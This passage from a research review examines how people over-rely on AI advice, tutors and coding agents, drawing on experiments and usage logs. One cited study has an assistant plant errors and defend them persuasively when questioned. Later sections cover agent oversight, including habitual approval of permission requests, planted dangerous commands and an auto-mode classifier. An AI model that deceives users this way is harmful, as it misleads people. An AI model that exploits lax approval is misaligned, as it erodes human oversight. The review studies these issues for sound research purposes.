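| Final answers that match the AI's | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Changed to the AI's answer, out of all cases | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Self-anchoring | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

The influence figures vary widely even though the agreement figures are similar. The radiologists reading MRI scans matched the AI in 71% of cases, but almost always because they had made the same diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The index of 0.00 may be slightly too low, since the paper's breakdown by experience and confidence gives small positive values for every subgroup.

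Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists ignored correct advice too often, and recommend telling them more about what the technology can do. But these radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the AI 80%, so always copying it would have gained them almost nothing. They were also the group least often misled by wrong advice. They switched for the better far more often than for the worse, so they could perhaps have gained by switching more, but the self-anchoring figure of 6.94 makes the problem sound worse than the accuracy figures support.

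Another of the new scores, "appropriate reliance", is harder to defend. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, the clinician gets credit only if they became more confident after seeing the advice. A radiologist who was already certain and stayed just as certain gets none. Experienced people who start out sure of themselves will therefore tend to score badly, however good their decisions are. The MRI group scored 0.28, well below what the researchers' formula predicts from chance.

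In the ECG study, when the AI gave a diagnosis without an explanation, novices changed their minds in about one case in four, always to the AI's answer, while experts did so in fewer than one in ten. If this difference holds elsewhere, the 20 experiments on novices in Raees and Papangelis's review probably overstate how readily professionals switch.

### What improves reliance

Raees and Papangelis sorted the interventions in their 22 studies by result. Those with positive results mostly made people do more of the thinking. They included making people think before they see the advice (cognitive forcing), giving a second opinion, presenting an explanation as a deduction, and getting people to put more effort into checking. Several interventions that only showed people more about the AI generally had no effect, such as highlighting influential features, showing similar examples and displaying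 the AI's uncertainty. Hard tasks and a poor first impression of the AI made reliance worse.

The medical studies also give reason for caution about explanations. In half the MRI cases, the AI's diagnosis came with a coloured map of the areas that had influenced it. When specialists ended up agreeing with the AI, they were wrong 15% of the time with the map and 7% without it. In the ECG study, novices changed their minds less often when they were given explanations, but a cardiologist had deliberately written 40% of those explanations to be wrong or irrelevant, so the novices may have had good reason to discount them.

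In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for ways people and an AI could do better together than either could alone. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions on science, factual claims, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of several people. The best rule for deciding whose answer to use raised accuracy to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limited the possible gain, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. Stronger models probably leave fewer mistakes for people to catch.

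On the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers also showed some participants its two likeliest answers with short explanations. Accuracy was 38.3% with this help and 28.4% without it, and the AI's own accuracy was 37.7%. Help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had right. The gain on questions it had wrong was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but people did no worse with help on the questions the AI got wrong, so it is safer to say that the help didn't make them better at catching its errors. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated because different people answered with and without help, so there are no first answers to compare.

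They also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people only the parts the AI was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents, had no effect on spotting deception, and lowered accuracy by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. In the deception tasks, the AI's smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

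### The forced first answer

The two-step design has a weakness as a guide to daily life, where people with an assistant often never produce an answer of their own. If a researcher had made Ruth work out all twenty bills first, she would have lost the choice between doing a bill herself and handing it over, which is what her 40% measures.

Schemmer and colleagues accept that asking people to answer before they see the advice changes the task. People who have already worked on a problem come to the advice prepared and may cling to their first answer, which could explain the low RAIR in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three kinds of cognitive forcing: showing advice only on request, making people wait for it, and making them answer before they see it. These reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations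 did. Researchers who use the two-step design are therefore measuring over-reliance with a procedure that tends to reduce it. Dzindolet and colleagues' participants likewise seemed to rely on the detector too little when they answered first.

Having to answer first also removes the main practical reason for using a system. By the time Tom sees the assistant's verdict on a crisp tube, he has already done the work, so accepting the verdict saves him no effort. Accuracy is therefore a fairer benchmark here than in the reminder experiments, where people might reasonably have given up points to save effort. But the results can't include over-reliance that comes from wanting to save effort, which is probably a large part of over-reliance in ordinary use. RAIR and RSR are more dependable for comparing two versions of an interface, since the first answer affects both, than for estimating how often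 people would accept a wrong answer at home.

If researchers drop the first answer and compare separate groups, as in Xu and colleagues' study, they learn how much advice helps on average but not whom it persuaded. Schemmer and colleagues suggest collecting answers from people who have no AI and using those answers to predict what each participant would have said alone. The predictions would be wrong for some participants, and researchers could not tell which ones.

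Experiments can also let people decide whether to ask for advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could request AI advice on any of six questions. They said "I don't know" about 16 percentage points less often than people who had no AI, and their share of correct answers was about 18 points lower. This happened even when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy. The usual two-step experiment would miss part of this effect because it makes everyone commit to an answer before the advice arrives.

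Advice given on request may still be better than unrequested advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which misleading advice swayed people less when they had requested it. This is compatible with the finding above, which compares advice on request with no advice. People who ask have at least noticed that they need help, whereas participants in a two-step experiment get the advice every time.

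## Experiments with chat assistants that will do the task on request

In a two-step advice experiment, participants can only keep their answer or change it. Someone with a chat assistant can also ask for a hint, ask it to check their working, or have it do the whole task, and can choose differently next time. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues recorded these choices for each problem in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026). In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised fractions online and then took a test without an assistant. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

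### Four levels of help

Participants worked through ten practice problems, such as (1/5 × 2/3) + 7/10, and saw the correct answer after each one. Then they took a test of six new problems without an assistant. One group practised without an assistant, while the other four had one beside each practice problem and knew in advance that they would take the test without it.

The assistant ran on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The researchers gave it the solution to every problem so that any number it gave would be correct. They instructed it to explain the method or name the next step, and to give a number only if the participant explicitly asked for one, in which case it had to do so without arguing. A full answer therefore almost always meant that the participant had decided to ask for it, whereas chat models often volunteer the solution to someone who only wanted a hint.

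The researchers sorted every practice problem into one of four levels, according to the most that the participant asked for while working on it.

| Level | What the participant asked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No use | No help with the problem | Working it out alone |
| Guided help | A method, a hint, or a check of working they had typed out | "how do i work this out?" |
| Intermediate result | A number on the way to the answer | The common denominator of two fractions |
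| Full answer | The value of the whole expression | Telling the assistant to solve it |

A program first found every number in a chat and recorded whether the participant or the assistant wrote it first, so that an assistant repeating a participant's own result didn't count as supplying it. A language model then labeled the chat using a set of written rules. It chose the intended label for all 198 dialogues held back for testing, but the researchers probably wrote those dialogues themselves, and real chats may be harder to label.

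One rule could also overstate reliance, because it counts participants as having asked for the full answer if they type a final value without showing any working and ask whether it is right. Someone who did the sum on paper and typed only "5/6?" to check it would get the same label as someone who had not tried the sum.

### Three figures from one group

One group of 137 people had only the assistant. Of these, 69% used it at least once and 39% asked for at least one full answer. On average, they asked for full answers on 18% of the problems, excluding the first practice problem. Any of these three figures could be reported as how much people relied on the assistant.

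The 69% is the share of people who used the assistant at all, so a person who asked for one hint counts the same as a person who asked for nine full answers. The 39% is the share of people who handed over at least one whole problem. The 18% is the share of problems that people handed over completely. It is the closest of the three to a reliance share, if only delegation counts as reliance.

The reliance share is higher if hints and partial results also count. The researchers' comparisons between groups imply that the assistant-only group asked for some kind of help on about 31% of problems.

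Since 61% of the group never asked for a full answer, the others must have asked for one on about 45% of their problems, so 18% was not a typical person's rate.

### When every answer is right

Whether 18% was too much depends on the aim. If it was to get the practice problems right, the benchmark was 100%, because the assistant was always right, and almost everyone was under-reliant. The advice measures can't show any over-reliance here either. RSR, the rate at which people keep a right answer against wrong advice, is undefined because there was no wrong advice, and someone who copied all ten answers would have a perfect RAIR.

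But the participants were practising for a test, and copying a correct answer removes the practice. Accuracy-based measures leave out this loss, which is the lost-practice term in the benchmark.

The assistant helped during practice, when the assistant-only group got 77% of the problems right and the group without an assistant got 68%. On the unaided test, the assistant-only group got 62% right and the group without an assistant got 65%.

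A difference this size could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.51. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a ratio of 0.80 means the odds were a fifth lower for people who had practised with the assistant. The interval includes both a large loss and a moderate gain. The experiment gives no evidence that access to the assistant harmed learning, but it can't rule out a loss of several percentage points.

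People who asked for full answers more often did worse on the test. Each extra 10 percentage points of problems handed over was associated with 32% lower odds of answering a test question correctly. Copying may have harmed learning, but people who struggle with fractions also have more reason to ask for answers and would do worse on the test anyway. The researchers adjusted for how confident people felt beforehand, but they had no test of skill from before the practice, and they acknowledge that prior ability may explain part of the link.

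Confidence predicted who asked for answers, just as it predicted who set reminders in the circles task. For each extra point on a five-point confidence scale, the odds of asking for a full answer fell by about two-thirds. General trust in AI didn't clearly predict who asked for one.

### Feedback and points

The researchers used the other three groups with an assistant to test ways of getting people to hand less work to it. In one group, people read a short note after each problem that a language model had written from their chats. The note described how they had used the assistant, how that affected the practice they got, and something to notice about their own understanding. The researchers told the model never to recommend using the assistant less, because they wanted to see what people would do once they noticed their own habits.

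People in another group earned 10 points for a right answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for a full answer. The points had no cash value. The last group had both the notes and the points.

| Group | People | Used the assistant | Asked for a full answer at least once | Problems with a full answer requested | Right on the unaided test |
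|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 146 | – | – | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 69% | 39% | 18% | 62% |
| Feedback | 144 | 67% | 38% | 13% | 67% |
| Points | 138 | 61% | 41% | 15% | 58% |
| Both | 139 | 53% | 33% | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues estimated the effect of feedback by comparing the two groups that received it with the two assistant groups that did not. Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a right answer on the test by about half (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant in the planned one-sided tests but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in two-sided tests. The feedback groups did no better than the group without an assistant, so at most the feedback prevented a loss.

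The figures in the table suggest that feedback worked by reducing how often people went on asking for full answers. It hardly changed how many people ever asked for one (38% against 39%). But people who had asked for one full answer asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. A researcher who counted only the people who ever asked for an answer would have missed this effect.

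The points had no clear effect on full answers (0.66, interval 0.31 to 1.40) or on the test (0.76, interval 0.50 to 1.18). They made people less likely to ask for any help at all (odds ratio 0.39), possibly including hints, although asking for a hint didn't lose them any points. Judged only by how often people asked for help, the points were the more successful intervention, but the people who earned them didn't learn more.

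### School mathematics and later studies

The best-known evidence that an assistant can harm learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and similar resources.

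During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without either tool, students who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the textbook group, and those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower.

Most conversations with GPT Base included a request for a solution, and students who used it didn't realise that they had learned less. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students also copied GPT Base's wrong answers. Part of the drop in exam performance may therefore come from practising mistakes, not only from having the work done for them.

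In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) supplied the assistant, GPT-5, with correct solutions. Participants could type "answer?" and get the solution at once. After 10 to 15 minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning, and participants did three more problems alone. In the first of three experiments, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems, and people who had never had it solved 74%.

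That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and the assistant made it easy to solve three. This removed 43 of the 163 people without an assistant but only 6 of the 191 with one, so fewer weak participants remained in the group without an assistant. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had help, and the gap shrank to 71% for the group with an assistant against 77% for the group without. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

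People who had used the assistant also skipped more of the final problems, although the difference was not significant in the second experiment. The researchers interpreted this as a loss of persistence, but pay didn't depend on right answers, so some participants may have decided the problems were no longer worth the effort once they had to do them alone.

In the second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who mainly asked for hints, 89% for those who said they hadn't used it, and 77% for people who had no assistant. Having an assistant and not using it can hardly have made people better at the problems than having none, so the 89% must partly reflect which people chose not to use it. The 65% may also partly reflect which people chose to ask for answers, even though the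 groups had done about equally well on the easy test at the start.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

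Some students broke the rules on the immediate test, more often in the AI group. Leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves the gain. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

The effect sizes below give the difference between two groups' scores in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A negative figure means that people who had used the assistant did worse alone than the comparison group.

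| Experiment | Task | Unaided score compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | School mathematics | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | School mathematics | −0.01 |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | −0.20 |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, third experiment | Reading | −0.42 |
| Maier and colleagues, assistant only | Fractions | about −0.09 |
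| Contractor and Reyes, same day | Unfamiliar topic | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | Unfamiliar topic | +0.21 |

The two results on fractions are compatible, because the uncertainty range for Maier and colleagues' figure is about −0.32 to +0.14. Maier and colleagues suggest that their participants lost less because they had to ask explicitly for a full answer, and fewer than 40% ever did. Their participants also knew from the start that they would have to manage alone.

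Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from using AI across 14 other experiments, but these differ greatly in what the AI would do and what the comparison group had instead. How students used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. Students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted much better essays, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote alone. Only about half a dozen students used it purely in this way, so this comparison is weak by itself. It is consistent with experiments that steered people towards hints or explanations, which raised later scores in four of six cases.

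Adults can also learn less at work when they use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards than those without it, and didn't finish significantly faster. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), Chen, Judicke and colleagues found that an AI tutor improved homework but had no significant effect on exams among 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs.

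This makes a reliance share hard to judge when someone is trying to learn. If Ruth asks an assistant about 70% of her Spanish exercises, she may be getting explanations that help her or answers that replace her practice. To set a benchmark for her, a researcher would need to know how much less she learns with each answer she requests. None of these experiments can measure that, because people chose how many answers to request.

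### How sure an assistant sounds

An earlier experiment measured whether people would rely on a chat assistant before seeing its answer. In *REL-A.I* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". Participants could rely on the hidden answer or say that they would look it up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for choosing to look it up.

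Participants relied on confident openings about 95% of the time and on doubtful ones, such as "It could be...", about 10% of the time. They relied on openings in between, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", about five percentage points more often when the AI usually sounded doubtful than when it usually sounded certain. They relied more on answers about mathematics than on answers about law, even when the wording was equally confident. A friendly greeting raised reliance by less than two percentage points on average.

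These figures show what people respond to, but not whether they relied too much. That depends on how often the hidden answers were right and on the points at stake. Looking something up also took no time in the game, since participants only had to say they would do it.

The openings came from nine models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The role of wording is still relevant, though. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment on medical questions in which people relied less on answers that expressed doubt in the first person than on answers that expressed it impersonally. The school mathematics experiment tested a bigger change, leaving the answer out of the reply, and this was enough to remove the loss on the exam.

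### Signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard logs

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with replies from a version of GPT-4 that gave planted errors. The participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses.

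For the article and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in a participant's work. For the rankings, they measured how much further participants' rankings were from the experts' ranking with the assistant than without it. They cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low scores.

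| Task | More common with high over-reliance | More common with low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Pasting whole paragraphs five or six times a minute, without editing | Pasting one to three times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
| Summarising | Scrolling quickly, then copying or pasting a long block | Reading the article first, then changing particular words |
| Survival ranking | Going back to the assistant for each item | Reading its reply once, then ranking alone |

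These patterns are plausible, and software could detect them while someone is still working. But part of the link with copying holds almost by definition, because anyone who pastes a paragraph containing three errors and doesn't edit it will hand in three errors. Some of the patterns also rest on few people. Only seven participants habitually went back to the assistant for each item. With 15 minutes per task, participants may also have pasted quickly to finish on time.

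Asking follow-up questions may not be a reliable sign of caution. Nine people paused during the ranking task and asked the assistant questions, such as why salt tablets would be useful. They had noticed that something might be wrong, but they still had high over-reliance scores. The researchers had instructed the assistant to defend its errors with convincing reasons, so the extra questions brought these people more false information. Counting follow-up questions as checking in a log would have made them look cautious.

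The researchers told everyone to use the assistant, so the logs show how people used its replies but not how often they would have chosen to do the task themselves.

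## Records of use outside the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the tasks and decides when an assistant is available. Companies that run assistants can see how people use them in ordinary life, often across millions of conversations. But their logs contain only the tasks people brought to the assistant.

### The missing denominator

Ruth used the assistant to split eight of her twenty bills. The company's log shows those eight, along with three questions about tipping, but not the twelve she worked out in her head. The log alone isn't enough to calculate her reliance share, which is the fraction of all her bills that she gave to the assistant. A friend who split only eight bills and gave them all to the assistant would leave the same eight entries, but the friend's reliance share would be 100%, while Ruth's is 40%.

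Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the log shows sixteen bills next year, Ruth may be handing over a larger share of her bills, or she may be eating out twice as often. She may also have switched from a rival company's assistant, whose log would show fewer bills.

Companies publish shares of messages, conversations or sessions, which describe how people use an assistant once they have opened it. These shares depend on what the researcher counts. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of students at one elite college, found that 80.3% of those who used AI had used it to explain concepts. In another study, 33.5% of conversations asked for technical explanations or solutions to assignments. The researchers behind the 2025 study attribute the gap to counting students rather than conversations. If ten students have ten conversations each, and eight of the students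 each ask for an explanation in one conversation, then 80% of students use AI for explanations but only 8% of conversations contain one.

### Records that include work done by hand

A car with driver assistance doesn't have this problem, because it can record both the miles people drive themselves and the miles they hand over. Simulators give the same kind of record, but on a route the researcher chose. In a naturalistic driving study, people drive their own routes for days, months or years while sensors record them. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes one that collects video, audio and vehicle data from cars with features ranging from emergency braking to Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed for long stretches of motorway. The study had been running for 37 months at the time of its published count.

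A record of when a driver has the assistance on gives a true reliance share, but the share depends on whether it is measured by distance or time, and on the mix of roads. Suppose Ruth drives 600 miles a month on motorways and 400 in town, and has the assistance on for 480 of the motorway miles and 20 of the town miles. She uses it for 50% of her distance. If she averages 60 miles an hour on motorways and 20 in town, she uses it for 9 of her 30 hours, or 30% of her time. In a month with a long holiday trip, she drives 1,600 motorway miles and the same 400 in town. She still uses the assistance for 80% of motorway miles and 5% of town miles, but her share of distance rises to 65%.

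To judge whether any of these shares is too high, a researcher needs to know what the driver was doing while the assistance was on and what was happening when the driver took over. Earlier large studies in the United States and Europe analysed mainly crashes and near-crashes, which show what went wrong when drivers relied on the system at the wrong time, but not how often they took over in time. The MIT researchers set out to analyse all the recorded driving.

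Software development also leaves a record of work done by hand, because version control, the software that stores a project's history, saves every line regardless of who wrote it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session and marks which lines of the saved code came from the person and which from the agent.

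Agents wrote 55.3% of the saved code on average, but few sessions were near that figure. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, which the researchers call vibe coding. In another 25.0% the person wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months.

The 55.3% appears to be an average over sessions, so a ten-line session counts as much as a thousand-line one. The share of all lines may be lower, judging by other figures in the paper. Security flaws appeared at a rate of 0.47 per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded sessions, 0.12 in sessions where people wrote everything, and 0.13 overall. If the overall rate pools all the lines, vibe-coded sessions can have contributed no more than about 6% of them.

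The record is also incomplete in the same way as a chat log, though less so. It covers only people who chose to log their sessions and leaves out projects on which they never opened an agent.

### What people ask ChatGPT to do

OpenAI staff and academic economists drew a large random sample of the messages that people on ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). A language model sorted the messages into categories, following a written definition of each.

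eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 49% of messages are "Asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% are "Doing" (having ChatGPT produce something, such as an email or a table), and 11% are "Expressing" (chat and feelings). The distinction between Asking and Doing resembles the one between taking advice and delegating. Among messages about work, Doing accounts for 56%.

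These figures don't measure how much of their work people hand over. If Ruth has ChatGPT write a report in one message and then asks nine questions about a train journey, her Doing share is 10%, although the report may have saved her a day. Someone who asks for the same report and then requests nine small changes could have a Doing share of 100%. The sample also leaves out company accounts, where people probably do a lot of their work.

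By mid-2025, Asking had reached 52% of messages because it had grown faster than Doing. Both kinds of message were increasing, so people may have delegated more tasks than before, and the larger share of Asking does not show that they were becoming more cautious about delegating.

### Handing over a task or working through it

For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic uses Claude to sort anonymised conversations into five types. It classifies each conversation as a whole rather than message by message. Two of the types count as automation and three as augmentation.

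| Type | What happens in the conversation | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The person sets a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the person sends it back for changes, such as a more casual tone | Automation |
| Task iteration | The person and Claude work on the task together | Augmentation |
| Validation | The person asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |
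| Learning | The person asks for explanations | Augmentation |

Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition that in November 2025, 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website, were augmentation and 45% were automation. Automation had been more common in August. According to the news site PPC Land, augmentation reached 53% in February 2026.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
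|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Similar conversations can fall into different groups. If Ruth asks Claude for a letter and then tells it to shorten the letter, that is a feedback loop and counts as automation. If she rewrites a paragraph herself and asks Claude to continue from there, it is probably task iteration and counts as augmentation. The labels also don't cover what happens after the conversation. Ruth might copy a letter from a directive conversation into her email and check every line, or she might discuss a letter for an hour and accept every suggestion.

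The logs leave out tasks people did alone, so the automation share, meaning the percentage of logged conversations in which a person hands over the whole task, can fall while that person hands over more. Suppose Ruth has ten letters to write in March and ten in April, and has one conversation for each letter that involves Claude. In March she hands two letters to Claude and writes eight alone, so the automation share is 100%. In April she hands over four, works on four with Claude and writes two alone. The share falls to 50%, although she handed over twice as many letters.

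| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Writes alone | 6 | 1 |
| Works through with Claude | 2 | 5 |
| Hands over to Claude | 2 | 4 |
| Automation share of conversations | 2 of 4, 50% | 4 of 9, 44% |
| Share of letters handed over | 2 of 10, 20% | 4 of 10, 40% |

An analyst who saw only the conversations would conclude that Ruth was delegating slightly less, although she handed over twice as many letters.

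People also move tasks from one product to another. Anthropic (2026) noted in the March edition that coding was shifting from the chat website to Claude Code and other software that connects directly to its models. A programmer who makes that move no longer appears in the Claude.ai figures and may well delegate more than before. In the June edition, Anthropic compared Claude.ai with Claude Code by rating how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task.

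The split between doing tasks oneself and handing them over also varies with the calendar. The share of Claude conversations that are personal rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because some students were on holiday. The split in any one week therefore reflects who was using Claude as well as how they preferred to work.

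The March edition also compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users gave fewer directive instructions and worked through more tasks jointly with Claude, the reverse of what Anthropic had suggested a year before. Claude rated their conversations as successful about 5 percentage points more often, and about 4 points more often after adjustment for the task, model, country and type of use. These users may have learned to use Claude better, but people who had found it useless would have left, and the logs don't include them.

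### Letting an agent act without approval

The one complete record in agent logs is of how people supervised the agent once it was running. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, and users could switch these requests off. Researchers can therefore count every session in which a person could have approved actions one by one, including those in which they chose not to.

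Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

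The company also looked at agents that its customers had built. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may look harder at plans because plans depend on their own aims, or because there are fewer of them to read.

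Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most personal and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The share of sessions without manual approval will rise sharply as a result, mostly because of the new default rather than a change in how much people trust the agent. The old default held the share down in a similar way, as Anthropic acknowledged in February. Some of the increase from 20% to 40% may have come from people finally changing a setting they had never liked.

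### Growing over-reliance or justified trust

People who approve an agent's actions less often as they gain experience may have learned where it is dependable, or they may have grown tired of approving things or careless because nothing has gone wrong lately. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Interruptions are weaker evidence of careful supervision than they look. A new user can refuse an action when the agent asks permission, but someone who has turned off permission requests can only interrupt, so the second user should interrupt more even if both object equally often. Experienced users may also let the agent do more in each turn. If the agent takes 5 actions per turn for a new user and 15 for an experienced one, interruptions in 5% and 9% of turns come to 1.0 and 0.6 per hundred actions. A fair comparison would have to add refusals to interruptions and divide by the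 number of actions.

The 97% approval rate has the same ambiguity, because a careful reader would also approve nearly every command if nearly every command were harmless. The more important question is whether the few commands people refuse are the right ones, and RAIR and RSR measure the equivalent for advice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also suggests planting faulty proposals, with the resulting action blocked, to see whether reviewers notice. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings imply.

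Anthropic has run a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one harmless request with a plainly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the clearest evidence that people approve many requests out of habit rather than judgement. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support its case for auto mode.

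Careless approval can be a reasonable choice if checking achieves little. Suppose one command in 2,000 is dangerous, reading a request takes five seconds, and a typical reader catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The reader would have to read about 14,700 requests, which would take about 20 hours, for each dangerous command caught. That is worthwhile for someone who could wipe a company's customer records, but not for someone who is building a game for friends and has a backup copy. Someone who caught 90% at the same speed would need only about three hours.

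People may not be able to check everything a system does. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. A researcher can't expect such people to review everything, and has to ask whether they review the right things.

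Records of results offer some evidence of whether people over-rely on a system, but they don't settle the question. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of the code that agents wrote in vibe-coded sessions and 55.9% in sessions where both contributed. They note that the agent may have produced better code in the vibe-coded sessions or that people may have looked at it less closely. Vibe-coded sessions also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as joint ones, which suggests less scrutiny, but people may choose vibe coding for quick experiments, where a flaw does little harm. Developers also stayed involved in vibe-coded sessions, objecting to or correcting the agent's work after nearly half of their requests, about as often as in other sessions.

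The most useful study would follow the same people from their first session to their 750th and periodically plant errors of known seriousness in their work. If their trust is justified, they should approve fewer actions by hand on tasks where the agent rarely fails, but keep catching serious errors on other tasks. If they are becoming over-reliant, they should catch fewer errors of every kind, including on tasks where the agent often fails.

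### Diaries and prompts at random moments

Logs omit tasks that people do without a system, such as splitting a bill in their head, but diary and experience-sampling studies can count them. In a diary study, people record each relevant task soon after doing it, including whether they used a system. Memory researchers have long used diaries to count everyday lapses. In an experience-sampling study, a phone prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing.

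For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents ticked which of 17 listed kinds of task they had used AI for in the past 30 days, from recipes to advice on a personal problem. Unlike counts of individual tasks, the answers show how varied people's use is but not how often they used AI for each kind of task. A respondent who planned one of ten trips with AI ticks the same box as one who planned all ten with it.

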